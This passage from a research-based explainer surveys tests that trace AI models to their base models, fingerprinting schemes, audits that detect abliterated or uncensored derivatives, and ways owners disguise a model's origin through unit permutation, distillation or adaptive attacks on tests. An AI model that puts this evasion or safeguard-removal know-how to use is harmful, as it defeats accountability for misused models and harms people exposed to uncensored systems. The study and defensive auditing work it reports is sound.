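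The tester repeats this for every control. More comparisons mean more chances for one of them to look significant by luck, so the researchers apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of controls, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. With two more invented controls, the calculation looks like this:

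| Control | Agreement with the chatbot | z | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third closest | 41% | 9.4 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 |
| Second closest | 49% | 5.8 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 |
| Closest | 54% | 3.6 | 0.00015 | 0.05 / 1 = 0.05 |

All three p-values are below their cut-offs, so the tester reports a match. Because a match already requires every comparison to pass, the correction makes the tester slightly more cautious than necessary.

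An investigator without a particular parent in mind can use a second version of the test. It finds which of the candidate and control models agrees most with the suspect. If that model is a control, the result is no match. Otherwise, the test checks whether that model agrees with the suspect significantly more than every other model does.

### How often the tester is right

Nikolić and colleagues tested this second version on two collections from Hugging Face, with over 600 models in total. One had ten base models with 1 to 4 billion weights and ten fine-tunes of each. The other had smaller models, including 57 base models, and 383 parent-child links. The researchers inferred some of those links from model names or similar weights, so that collection's answer key is less reliable. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95% and recall 80 to 90%.

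| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Precision falls as the number of prompts grows. With few prompts, only large differences in agreement are significant, and those usually come from descent. With more prompts, small differences become significant too, and some of them come from similar training data or a similar purpose. A low p-value only rules out luck in the choice of prompts, so adding prompts cannot show why two models agree.

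Recall also has an upper limit, because the true parent had the highest agreement in only 93% of cases in the first collection and 89% in the second.

The choice of controls matters even more. With random sets of only four controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The second collection includes specialised models, such as those for medicine or programming. Two unrelated programming models may agree far more with each other than with four general chatbots, and the tester would wrongly report that one descends from the other. An investigator can reduce this risk by choosing controls with the same purpose as the suspected parent.

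Precision was close to 100% when the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, but the wrong parents in that experiment were random models. A real investigator would probably suspect a model that resembles the chatbot, which is a harder case.

Even with good controls, the tester may wrongly report descent if two developers train on the same text. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the tester to Pythia-1.4B and a version trained separately on nearly the same data with duplicates removed. The two agreed on 80% of prompts, while Pythia-1.4B and one of its real fine-tunes agreed on 77%. With the ten base models from the first collection as controls, the tester would have reported descent with a p-value of about 0.00001.

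The tester also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. The largest model in the experiments had about 4 billion weights, far fewer than many current chatbots. The tester is cheap to run, though. Nikolić and colleagues reduced the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500 with similar accuracy by choosing prompts to which known models give different answers. Choosing prompts this way loses the formal statistical guarantee, but it would help when a service charges for each message or limits how many a customer can send.

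### Shared wrong answers

A chatbot given an unfinished sentence might reply that the message seems incomplete, and its first word would then reveal more about the chat format than about the base model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared several methods on 770 pairs of models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, sending each model prompts in its recommended format. Its main measure, AUC, is the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, so guessing gives 0.5. The Nikolić tester's similarity score reached an AUC of only 0.556 in this comparison, but 0.988 when every model received plain text without a chat format.

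Stemma, the researchers' own method, avoids the problem by comparing the answers models choose instead of their wording. It uses multiple-choice questions from a public exam collection, so "B", "The answer is B" and a paragraph ending in B all count as the same answer.

Most exam questions can't help identify a model's origin because any capable model gets them right. Stemma starts with 3,000 questions and keeps 40 that the base model answers wrongly. The base model must choose the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and prefer it by a clear margin so that a little fine-tuning is unlikely to change it. Unrelated models should rarely give that answer. The name comes from stemmatics, in which scholars trace how manuscripts descend from one another by looking for variants that copyists passed on.

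Selecting the questions makes related and unrelated models much easier to tell apart. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its instruction-tuned version 32 times and the same answer as the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B 21 times. On the 40 selected questions, the numbers were 39 and 10. Each question has four options, so random guessing would produce ten matches on average.

To test a suspect chatbot, the investigator asks each of the 40 questions four times with the options in different orders, for a total of 160 prompts. If the chatbot gives the base model's answer 130 times, its score is 130/160, or 0.81. Unreadable replies count as mismatches.

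Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 on the 770 pairs. With a threshold that allowed 1% false matches, it detected 87.8% of the related pairs. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues varied the system prompts, the sampling settings and other features of the service, and the detection rate was 93.5%. With plain text throughout, Stemma's AUC was slightly lower than the Nikolić tester's, but it found more related pairs at the 1% threshold.

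A false-match rate of 1% is acceptable for testing one strong suspicion, but a search through 100 unrelated base models would produce one false match on average. Zhang and colleagues also counted two models as related if they belonged to the same family, so a high score does not distinguish a parent from a sibling. The method needs the base model's token probabilities to choose the questions, but anyone can compute these for an open-weight model.

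Like the Nikolić tester, Stemma assumes that the people running the suspect model have not adapted it to the test. Stemma's questions come mainly from one public collection, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness. They also warn against basing an accusation on a score alone.

### The order of the training data

The Pythia example shows that agreement between two models is ambiguous, because they can behave alike if they were trained on the same text. Kuditipudi and colleagues get around this by using the order in which the models were trained on the text, because that order normally differs between separate training runs.

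Developers usually shuffle their training data. A model tends to predict text it saw late in training slightly better than text it saw early, and its derivatives inherit this pattern. Even if an unrelated model was trained on all the same passages, how well it predicts them should not correlate with their order in the first model's training.

The test takes a large sample of passages from the base model's training data and measures how probable the suspect model finds each one. Some passages are easier than others for any model, so the researchers subtract the score of an unrelated reference model. They then calculate the same rank correlation as in the Stanford test, here between these adjusted scores and the passages' positions in training. In this invented example, 1 is the earliest passage, or the one with the lowest score:

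```
position in training     1   2   3   4   5
rank of adjusted score   2   1   3   5   4
```

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8. Correlations in practice are much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages to detect them. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 would be ten times the usual chance variation.

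Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers published the training data in the order it was used. The p-value was on the order of 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from fine-tunes that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test also gives the right answer for the models that confused the Nikolić tester:

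| Model compared with Pythia-1.4B | Next-token agreement | p-value from Pythia-1.4B's training order |
|---|---|---|
| Its fine-tune | 77% | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Separately trained version | 80% | 0.96 |

It also exposed the mislabelled release of Pythia-2.8B, whose answers matched the training order of the wrong dataset with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

These p-values are exact as long as the developer shuffled the data, and they don't depend on a good choice of controls. The main obstacle is that most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data, let alone its order. The large company in the chatbot example could run the test privately, but outsiders would have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

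Most of the experiments also used the suspect's exact token probabilities, which a chatbot service may not reveal. The researchers showed how to estimate them from the text of the answers. With three million short prompts and one answer to each, they got a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B itself. Testing a fine-tuned derivative would probably take more prompts. They estimated that a large test would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of a small OpenAI model. Money is therefore not the main difficulty, but a service might well notice a customer who sends millions of sentence fragments.

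A related test uses text that the suspect model has already produced, such as social media posts, without prompting it. One version looks in this text for phrases from the base model's training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from data used later in training, which requires at least several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another version repeats the last stage of the base model's training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained copies. This worked with a few hundred tokens in experiments with very small models, but it could no longer detect the link when the suspect had undergone further training on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

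### Image generators

Image generators can be compared by the visual features of their pictures instead of by next tokens. *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Ha, Ding and colleagues, describes a method that sends detailed prompts to a suspect image generator and turns each picture into a list of numbers with a general-purpose image analysis model. The method does the same for a pool of base models and compares the distributions using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate.

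A statistical test then determines whether the suspect is a fine-tune of a model in the pool or was trained from scratch. Ha and colleagues report high accuracy for fine-tunes of seven widely used generators, even after someone edited the pictures or slightly altered the weights. They also traced models from popular public sites. Removing a concept from a generator differs from these changes because it is meant to alter what the model draws.

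*CSF* (2026) describes another method that needs only query access. It identifies some relationships much more clearly than others. An adapted version of the Flux generator scored 0.857 against Flux and 0.143 against each of five other base models, but Stable Diffusion 1.2 scored 0.571 against version 1.5 and 0.429 against the larger SDXL.

### Planted fingerprints

The methods described so far rely on traits that a model acquired by accident. A developer can also plant a fingerprint on purpose by training the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, called a key. If a suspect chatbot gives the right responses to enough keys, it almost certainly descends from the developer's model.

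*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) explains why good pairs of keys and responses are hard to choose. A key made of random tokens barely affects the model's normal behaviour, but a service could easily filter out such odd messages. An ordinary sentence is less conspicuous, but training the model to answer it with a random word damages the model's performance. The paper's solution is to choose a response that is sensible but uncommon.

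Suppose the key is "On rainy afternoons my grandmother liked to", and the model's most probable next words are these (the numbers are invented):

```
read 50%   sleep 20%   bake 12%   |   knit 5%   paint 3%   sing 2%
```

The words before the line cover at least 80% of the probability, and the developer rules them out as too common. The developer then picks one of the next three at random, say "paint", and trains the model to give it. An unrelated model can't favour all three words at once, so its average chance of giving the chosen word is at most one in three.

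This makes it possible to limit false matches without any control models. If the developer plants M fingerprints, chooses each response from k words, and claims a match only when more than m responses are correct, then

false-match rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/k)²)

With 50 fingerprints, three possible words for each and a threshold of 35 matches, the false-positive rate is at most about 1.5 in a million. This limit applies even to a model trained on the same text, as long as the random choices stay secret.

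Testing a service for a fingerprint exposes the key to the service's operator, and operators of other services may learn to block it. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each fingerprint may work only once, and they planted 24,576 in Llama-3.1-8B without much loss of performance. A developer who supplies a model privately to several companies can give each copy different fingerprints and later tell which copy leaked. This does not help with a public release, where everyone downloads the same file.

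This works only if the large company in the chatbot example planted its fingerprints before releasing the model, since it cannot add them to copies that people have already downloaded. The investigator also needs the company's cooperation, because only the company knows the keys.

Planted fingerprints often fail to survive in derivatives. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) compared several methods on 48 derivatives of six base models. The planted secret responses appeared in 52% of tests for Instructional Fingerprinting and 58% for Chain & Hash. Three methods with access to the models' weights identified the right base model every time, though that score measures something different from how often a secret response appears.

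Averages like these hide large differences. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used Instructional Fingerprinting to plant secret responses in three models and measured how many remained after common changes. Ranges cover results from different datasets or merging methods.

| Change | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 70–80% | 0% | 0% |
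| Merging | 0–100% | 0% | 0–100% |
| Pruning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Their own scheme, SIMPRINT, spreads a 64-bit signature over 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers, so it does not depend on any single response. The model's existing answers already fit the signature for about half the questions, and the developer changes the rest. An error-correcting code can then recover the signature even if some answers later change. It groups the answers into 24 blocks and can tolerate eight wrong blocks or 16 unreadable ones.

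Hong and colleagues recovered the signature after every change they tried, including merges that left five older schemes with scores of 4.1% or less on Qwen3 8B. The result is promising, but it comes from the scheme's own designers and covers only three models. The scheme requires the developer to register the signature and secret settings with a timestamping service before release. Otherwise, someone could question a finished model, choose settings to fit its answers and claim the model as their own.

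Several correct responses to a developer's secret prompts are strong evidence that a model descends from that developer's model, but the absence of such responses proves very little, because routine quantisation may have erased the planted fingerprint or the developer may never have planted one.

### Long conversations and resold access

All these methods treat a model's typical answers as fixed, but those answers also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Tian studied this among resellers, who sell discounted access to well-known closed models. A dishonest reseller could use the real model for the first few turns and then switch to a cheaper one. The software usually resends the whole conversation with every new message, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, a switch after the fourth turn would have saved the reseller 52 to 61% of the bill.

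It would also make the substitute harder to recognise. Tian trained a classifier to identify models from their writing, and measured how often it detected that a reply did not come from the model the customer had paid for.

| Model paid for | Substitute | Detected in its own conversation | Detected after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
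| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |

The substitute model takes on the style of the earlier replies. When Tian rewrote those replies in the style of a third model, the substitute's next answer moved towards that style. The effect was still present six turns after the switch, and copied phrases do not explain it. It was much weaker for GPT-6.1 Sol than for Claude Sonnet, at least with this classifier. Training the classifier on conversations that included a switch helped only with substitutes it had seen in training.

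Short test questions, such as a request for a random number, still exposed the substitutes after a switch. But they also flagged genuine models as substitutes, because a long conversation changes a model's answers too. Asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma-3-27B usually chose 3 in a new conversation and 7 in a long one. An auditor who collected reference answers only from new conversations would have flagged the genuine Gemma in every long session and the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of them.

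Tian's remedy is to give the reference model the same conversation history. The auditor sends a real conversation to the official version of the model four times, then ranks the reseller's reply among the four official ones by how typical it is of that model. An honest reseller's reply should come last of the five about 20% of the time, so a single last place proves nothing. Four in a row would happen by chance only 0.16% of the time. The actual test combines the ranks from several turns, so it can flag a substitute whose replies don't always come last. After four turns it detected 81% of the substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions, and it cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. The auditor has to collect the official replies at about the same time as the reseller's, because providers change their models and settings.

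This test checks whether a service is running the exact model it claims to run. The nameless chatbot's operator has made no such claim, and an uncensored derivative could fail the test even against its true base model because the two differ. The investigator can still avoid the underlying mistake by sending each prompt in a new conversation and giving the candidate models the same context. A hidden system prompt is harder to match, and if it contains sample replies written by another model, the chatbot's style may resemble that model instead of its base.

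## Whether the origin stays traceable after safeguards are removed

The nameless chatbot refuses nothing, so somebody has probably removed its safeguards. The investigator needs to know whether tests that recognise ordinary derivatives still work on such a model. A short argument suggests that they should:

1. Removing safeguards usually changes a model's weights only a little.
2. Lineage tests measure features that such a change leaves almost intact.
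3. The origin of an uncensored derivative therefore usually stays traceable.

The argument that a model's origin stays traceable after its safeguards are removed is fairly convincing if the modifier only wanted the model to stop refusing requests. It does not cover a modifier who also wants to hide where the model came from, and few researchers have tested the conclusion directly.

### How much the weights change

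Some of the best evidence that removing safeguards is a narrow change comes from *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026). An "abliterated" model is one whose refusals somebody removed by editing the weights directly. Hurtado subtracted the weights of base models from those of their derivatives and measured how much of the difference followed a single pattern, in which every row of a matrix changes by some multiple of the same list of numbers. One pattern accounted for at least half of the change in about 51 of 57 uncensored derivatives, but in only about 8 of 37 models modified for harmless reasons.

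A concentrated change is not necessarily a small one, and Hurtado does not give the overall size of the changes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that removing the safeguards changes a weight matrix by 2% of its size. Picture the original matrix as an arrow 100 units long and the change as a 2-unit arrow attached to its tip. Whichever way the short arrow points, it can turn the long one by little more than one degree. The cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is therefore at least

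√(1 − 0.02²) = √0.9996 ≈ 0.9998

An unrelated model of the same shape would score close to zero.

Quantising the uncensored model afterwards would make little difference. The four-bit copy of Mistral-7B that Bin Adil and Aamir examined had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original, or an angle of 3.6 degrees. If quantisation affected the uncensored model in the same way, this angle would at worst add to the one from removing the safeguards. The result would be within 4.8 degrees of the base model, a cosine similarity of at least 0.9965. On these numbers, routine quantisation changes the weights more than removing the safeguards does.

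Some uncensored derivatives have probably changed more, because people also make them by ordinary fine-tuning or merge them with other models. But weight tests have still worked after much heavier changes. Used in reverse, the formula shows that two models with a cosine similarity of c must differ by at least √(1 − c²) of the original's size. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 2 7B with six of its derivatives. The table gives the results and the smallest change that each cosine similarity allows.

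| Derivative of Llama 2 7B | Tokens of further training | Cosine similarity of weights | Smallest possible change | AttnDiff score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 6% | 0.999 |
| Vicuna | 370 million | 0.999 | 5% | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.997 | 8% | 0.999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.939 | 34% | 0.996 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.530 | 85% | 0.989 |
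| Llemma | 700 billion or more | 0.505 | 86% | 0.986 |

Even the lightest fine-tunes changed the weights by more than twice the 2% used as an illustration. Llemma's weights changed by at least 86% of their original size, yet the Stanford alignment test still linked the model to Llama 2.

### What the tests measure

The last column of the table comes from the researchers' own test, AttnDiff, which needs weight access. It examines attention, the numbers that set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The investigator runs the model on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and records how attention shifts between them. AttnDiff reduces each shift to a few singular values, then uses a similarity measure called CKA to compare the pattern across 60 pairs with the suspected parent's. This takes about five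 minutes for a 7B model on one graphics card.

Only ten of the test's 60 pairs concern safety, so most of the test has little to do with refusals. The Stanford tests use the order of the hidden units, which also has little to do with refusals. Someone who removes refusals has no reason to reorder the units or to change how the model processes a sentence about geometry.

Thakur and Khoury tested a roughly similar change by merging low-rank adapters, which also alter a matrix along only a few directions, into small language models. The merged models scored at least 0.996 out of 1 against their parents, while no unrelated model scored above 0.004. The adapters were not meant to remove refusals, but the purpose of a change does not affect how the score is calculated.

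AttnDiff separates related from unrelated models less cleanly than its scores for Llama 2's derivatives suggest. In a larger comparison of 36 related and 33 unrelated models, a threshold of 0.25 caught every related model but also matched eight unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.9 produced no false matches but missed eight related models. AttnDiff can also give a model a high score for imitating another model's outputs. FuseLLM-7B combines three models through their outputs instead of their weights. Its weights are nearly identical to Llama 2's and almost unrelated to those of OpenLLaMA and MPT, yet AttnDiff scored it at about 0.8 against both OpenLLaMA and MPT. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success, but it would mislead an investigator trying to find out whose weights somebody took.

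The argument is weaker for an investigator who has only query access, because the edit is meant to change the model's answers. Still, the main answer-based tests rarely touch on anything a model would refuse. The Nikolić tester uses unfinished everyday sentences, and Stemma uses exam questions. According to Hurtado, public uncensored models also lose only a little general knowledge and somewhat more mathematical skill. But two models can have the same exam score and different wrong answers, and Stemma depends on the wrong answers. It is not yet known how well those wrong answers survive the removal of safeguards.

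### A fingerprint made from refusals

Xu and Sheng put the argument to an unusually hard test by building a fingerprint from the behaviour that an uncensored derivative lacks. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests and recorded its average internal state for each group. The difference between the two averages is a vector, and its direction is the fingerprint. They compare two models by computing a single cosine similarity between their fingerprints. The method needs access to the weights, but about 500 requests are enough for a stable result.

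| Compared with the base model | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Quantised copies | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Models with adapters | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tunes | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merges | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Two uncensored derivatives | 0.47 and 0.50 |

Among eight independently trained models, no pair had a similarity above 0.04. The two uncensored derivatives were therefore still clearly traceable to their origin, even by the feature their makers had set out to change. Both scored well above 0.2, the threshold Xu and Sheng suggest for recognising a family.

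However, the paper tested only two uncensored models, and it does not specify which base model they were compared with. Both derive from Llama 3 8B, but the paper's list of base models contains only Llama 3.1 versions. If the researchers used Llama 3.1 as the reference, some of the drop to 0.5 may reflect the difference between the two releases.

Xu and Sheng also propose using such a drop as a sign that somebody has tampered with a model's safeguards. Their other results make this doubtful, because a low score may only mean that somebody changed the model heavily for other reasons. A pruned derivative of Llama 3.1 had a similarity of only about 0.3 to its siblings, and a distilled one mostly scored between 0.53 and 0.63, but the researchers listed neither as uncensored.

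The size of the drop also seems to vary widely. Messenger's *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents AMS, a scanner that measures a similar refusal direction. The direction's similarity to the original was 0.30 in one uncensored version of Llama 3.1 and 0.84 in a version of Gemma 2. A third model, DarkIdol, kept the direction intact even though it complied with 97% of harmful requests. Even 0.30 is far above what Xu and Sheng found between unrelated models, although the two measures may not be directly comparable.

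### Removing a subject from an image generator

An experiment on image generators also tested whether a deliberate removal hides a model's origin. *CSF* describes a method of prompting a generator for loosely specified subjects, such as a dangerous animal in a dimly lit studio, and recording which animals appear in the pictures. One family of generators might produce mostly tigers and another mostly wolves. Fine-tuning rarely covers such unusual combinations, so derivatives tend to produce the same subjects as their base model. With 42 prompts and 30 pictures for each, the method matched all 13 derivatives in the main test to the correct base model out of six. At commercial prices, this would cost about $50 per model.

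The researchers then removed animals from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested it with animal prompts alone. It still scored 0.857 against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.143 against each of the other five base models. Each score follows from the number of prompts on which that base model was the closest match:

score = (matches + 1) / (prompts + 2)

A score of 0.857 (6/7) is what five matches out of five would give, although the paper mentions nine prompts, and either sample would be very small.

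Erasing animals also differs from removing safeguards because it takes away an ability, whereas an uncensored derivative keeps its base model's abilities with fewer restrictions. The experiment was in one respect harder than a real investigation, since its prompts were about the subject the researchers had removed. Someone tracing an uncensored image generator could use prompts about unrelated subjects, such as flowers or furniture.

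No published study appears to have run lineage tests on a large set of uncensored derivatives. Hurtado's registry could supply the models for one, since it lists 273 models, including many uncensored derivatives of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Running the Stanford tests or AWM on them would show how often the origin stays traceable, including for models whose makers did more than remove refusals.

### Whether somebody removed the safeguards

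Lineage tests are useful for tracing uncensored models because removing safeguards leaves their results largely unchanged. For the same reason, they cannot show whether a model's safeguards are intact. For example, an ordinary quantised copy and an uncensored derivative of the same model could both have a cosine similarity above 0.99 to it.

Hurtado's audit assumes the base model is known and is designed to detect whether somebody has removed the candidate model's refusals. A platform could use it to screen a file before anyone deploys it. One of the two signals the audit combines is the refusal gap, which measures how differently a model responds internally to harmful and harmless requests. Hurtado divides the candidate's gap by the base model's. The result is close to 1 if the refusals are intact and falls towards 0 as they disappear.

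The other signal is the share of the weight change that follows a single pattern, calculated from the singular values σ of the difference between the two models' matrices:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the share is 9/11, or 0.82. A high share suggests a targeted edit.

The refusal gap and the weight signal each compensate for a weakness of the other. The refusal gap misses some models whose makers removed refusals in less typical ways. The weight signal detects many of those, but it also responds to harmless, concentrated edits. Hurtado puts both signals on a common scale and adds them.

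The main test used the 57 uncensored and 37 harmlessly modified models. The AUC column in the table shows how well each signal separated the two groups. For the other two columns, Hurtado set the threshold without using any models from the family under test, which is closer to how a platform would use the audit.

| Signal | AUC | Uncensored models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
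| Weight change | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

With a threshold chosen using all the models, the combined audit missed four of the 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged five of the 37 others, including two of the nine merged models.

A false-alarm rate of 11% would be a serious problem on a large platform. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 uploads are uncensored. The audit would catch nine of them and wrongly flag about 109 of the other 990, so fewer than one flag in twelve would be correct. Hurtado therefore recommends that a flag lead to manual review rather than automatic rejection.

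The real rate could be even higher, because the harmless group contained no models with strengthened refusals. In a separate check, a model whose refusals Hurtado had restored and reinforced got the highest possible score on the weight signal, just as an uncensored model might. Only the refusal gap can distinguish the two. The labels for which models were uncensored are more reliable. Hurtado assigned them by having a guard model (a model trained to judge other models' answers) assess each model's responses to harmful requests. A second guard model from another developer agreed on 55 of the 59 models it checked.

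AMS does less well, classifying 10 of 14 models correctly in its own evaluation. It cannot detect cases like DarkIdol, which no longer refuses harmful requests but still shows the internal signs of refusal. For such models, sending harmful requests and reading the answers is more informative than examining the internal state. The investigator in the chatbot example already knows how the chatbot answers such requests.

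Coslett (2026), in *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure*, addresses a third question, whether a model is still exactly the one it is supposed to be. Published uncensored models from two families failed this identity test by 7.6 to more than 2,300 times its acceptance threshold. Coslett's company has applied for patents on related technology. The result is consistent with the origin staying traceable, because identity tests are meant to react to small changes and lineage tests are meant to tolerate them. Failing an identity test does not by itself show that somebody removed the safeguards, since a harmless modification could also cause a failure.

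### When the declared base model is wrong

Both of Hurtado's signals compare the candidate with a base model, so the audit's reliability depends on choosing the right one. The audit can still work if the auditor chooses the wrong one by mistake. When Hurtado compared an uncensored version of Qwen3 with the pretrained model instead of the instruction-tuned one it came from, the weight signal fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the edit.

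The problem is much bigger when the declared base model is itself uncensored. The audited model then hardly differs from its declared base, and neither has much of a refusal gap, so the audit flags nothing. Hurtado tried this with two uncensored models, and the audit missed both.

Even a truthful declaration of the base model can mislead an audit. In the chatbot example, a third account copied a quantised version of the hobbyist's model. If that account truthfully named the hobbyist's model as the base, an audit against it would find only the effects of quantisation, because the hobbyist had already removed the safeguards. To find the removal, the investigator has to compare the chatbot with the large company's original release.

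A high lineage score does not solve this problem, because an uncensored sibling is a close relative of the candidate. Hurtado proposes accepting only base models whose origin has been verified, for example through a hash signed by the original developer. Scanning the candidate against a database of original releases, as Cisco's kit does, could identify the right base model without relying on the uploader. The investigator could then obtain a signed copy and run the audit against it. Hurtado also suggests auditing the declared base model but has not tested the idea.

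Somebody can also make a false claim in the other direction, by presenting their own model as the parent of a successful one. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a test that tries to reject such claims. It needs the weights of the alleged parent P and child C, as well as the weights θ₀ from which the parent's own training began. From these it constructs a third model:

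θ(new) = θ₀ + θ(P) − θ(C)

If a weight was 0.400 at the start, 0.412 in the parent and 0.413 in the child, it is 0.399 in the constructed model. The constructed model represents what the child lost or changed during fine-tuning, so it and the child together should account for the parent's knowledge. To check this for language models, Shang and colleagues give all three the same 300 questions, collect five answers to each, and use a small trained network to turn the answers into vectors. The score is the similarity between the parent's vector and a combination of the other two.

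Unlike most lineage scores, this one falls clearly with each generation. For one group of image classifiers, scores clustered around 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. In the Llama family, the test distinguished parents from more distant relatives with an AUC of 0.977. This could help an investigator work out the order of steps between the large company's model and the chatbot. But the starting weights are often unavailable. For Llama, the researchers had to treat Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point and its early fine-tunes as the parents.

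### Owners who hide the parent

Someone who wants to hide a modified model's origin has a reason to change the features that lineage tests measure, even if the changes have no other benefit. A determined owner can defeat some of these tests. Hurtado defeated the audit on one small model, which stayed uncensored and kept most of its abilities.

Somebody can rearrange a model's hidden units without changing its answers, much as an obfuscator rearranges a program. Thakur and Khoury disguised fine-tuned models from four public families in this way. Plain cosine similarity to the base model fell by more than 93% in every case, while their own score, which ignores the order of the units, changed by less than one part in ten million. Disguises that leave a model's behaviour unchanged are therefore a problem mainly for the simplest tests.

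Disguises that do change the model's behaviour are harder to deal with. Their closest counterpart in code is partial rewriting. Rewriting takes labour but need not make a program worse, whereas altering a trained model usually reduces its performance, and the important question is by how much.

Thakur and Khoury measured this loss of performance in small experimental networks. Reducing their score to the level of unrelated models made the network only 1.5% worse at its task, and pushing it reliably below that level made it 12% worse. A loss of 1.5% would not deter many people. However, the experiment covered one kind of attack on networks far smaller and simpler than a language model, so a real chatbot could lose more or less performance.

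The trial of AttnDiff used only one pair of real language models, from the Gemma 2 family. The simulated attacker knew how the test worked, had seen some of its sentence pairs, and could train the model for 96 steps to lower the score. Before the attack, the score was 0.992.

| Sentence pairs the attacker had seen | Score on those pairs | Score on the remaining pairs | Score on 60 new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
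| 12 of 60 | 0.738 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| 24 of 60 | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
| 36 of 60 | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| 48 of 60 | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.988 |

The attack mostly affected the sentences the attacker had seen, and even on those the score stayed far above the typical level for unrelated models. An investigator can therefore get some protection by keeping the test sentences secret and writing new ones for each case. *CSF* makes a similar point about image prompts, since an owner cannot prepare for every combination a tester might invent. But 96 steps is a very short training run, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the trial does not show how well AttnDiff would withstand an attacker without that limit.

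Shang and colleagues tried a wider range of changes. Their test recognised 97% of true descendants in a Llama family and 99% in a Qwen family when nothing had been done to disguise them, with false-match rates of 2% and 1%. Adding a little random noise to the weights had no noticeable effect. Heavy pruning lowered the detection rate, more so for language models and image generators than for image classifiers. Pruning also damaged the models, so an owner who used it to hide a model's origin would have a worse product to offer.

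Distillation obscured the origin more effectively. The researchers trained small image classifiers to imitate a descendant of the protected model, so these students inherited no weights from either model. To test a student's origin, they first had to distil it back into a network with the same structure as the protected model.

| Model tested | Accuracy at its task | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
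| Direct descendant, no distillation | 89.9% (protected model) | 99% |
| Best student | 65.4% | 76% |
| Middle student | 50.3% | 54% |
| Worst student | 48.6% | 36% |

For the best student, the test missed nearly a quarter of models, though Shang and colleagues describe the result as almost perfect detection. They expect better students to be easier to detect because they would retain more of the original's knowledge. That is plausible, but even their best student was far less accurate than the protected model, so the experiment does not show how detectable a good copy would be. It also included no language models.

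In all these trials, the people who designed a test also designed the attacks on it. Tang and colleagues likewise report that their own method, which tracks how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer, withstood adaptive attacks. An independent team with more time and a reason to succeed might find stronger attacks. There is even less evidence that tests based on a chatbot's answers can withstand attacks, because both the Nikolić tester and Stemma rest on the assumption that nobody is trying to evade them. If the chatbot's answers match no known base model, the investigator cannot tell whether the base model is missing from the list of candidates or somebody has disguised the chatbot's origin.

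## How much a match proves

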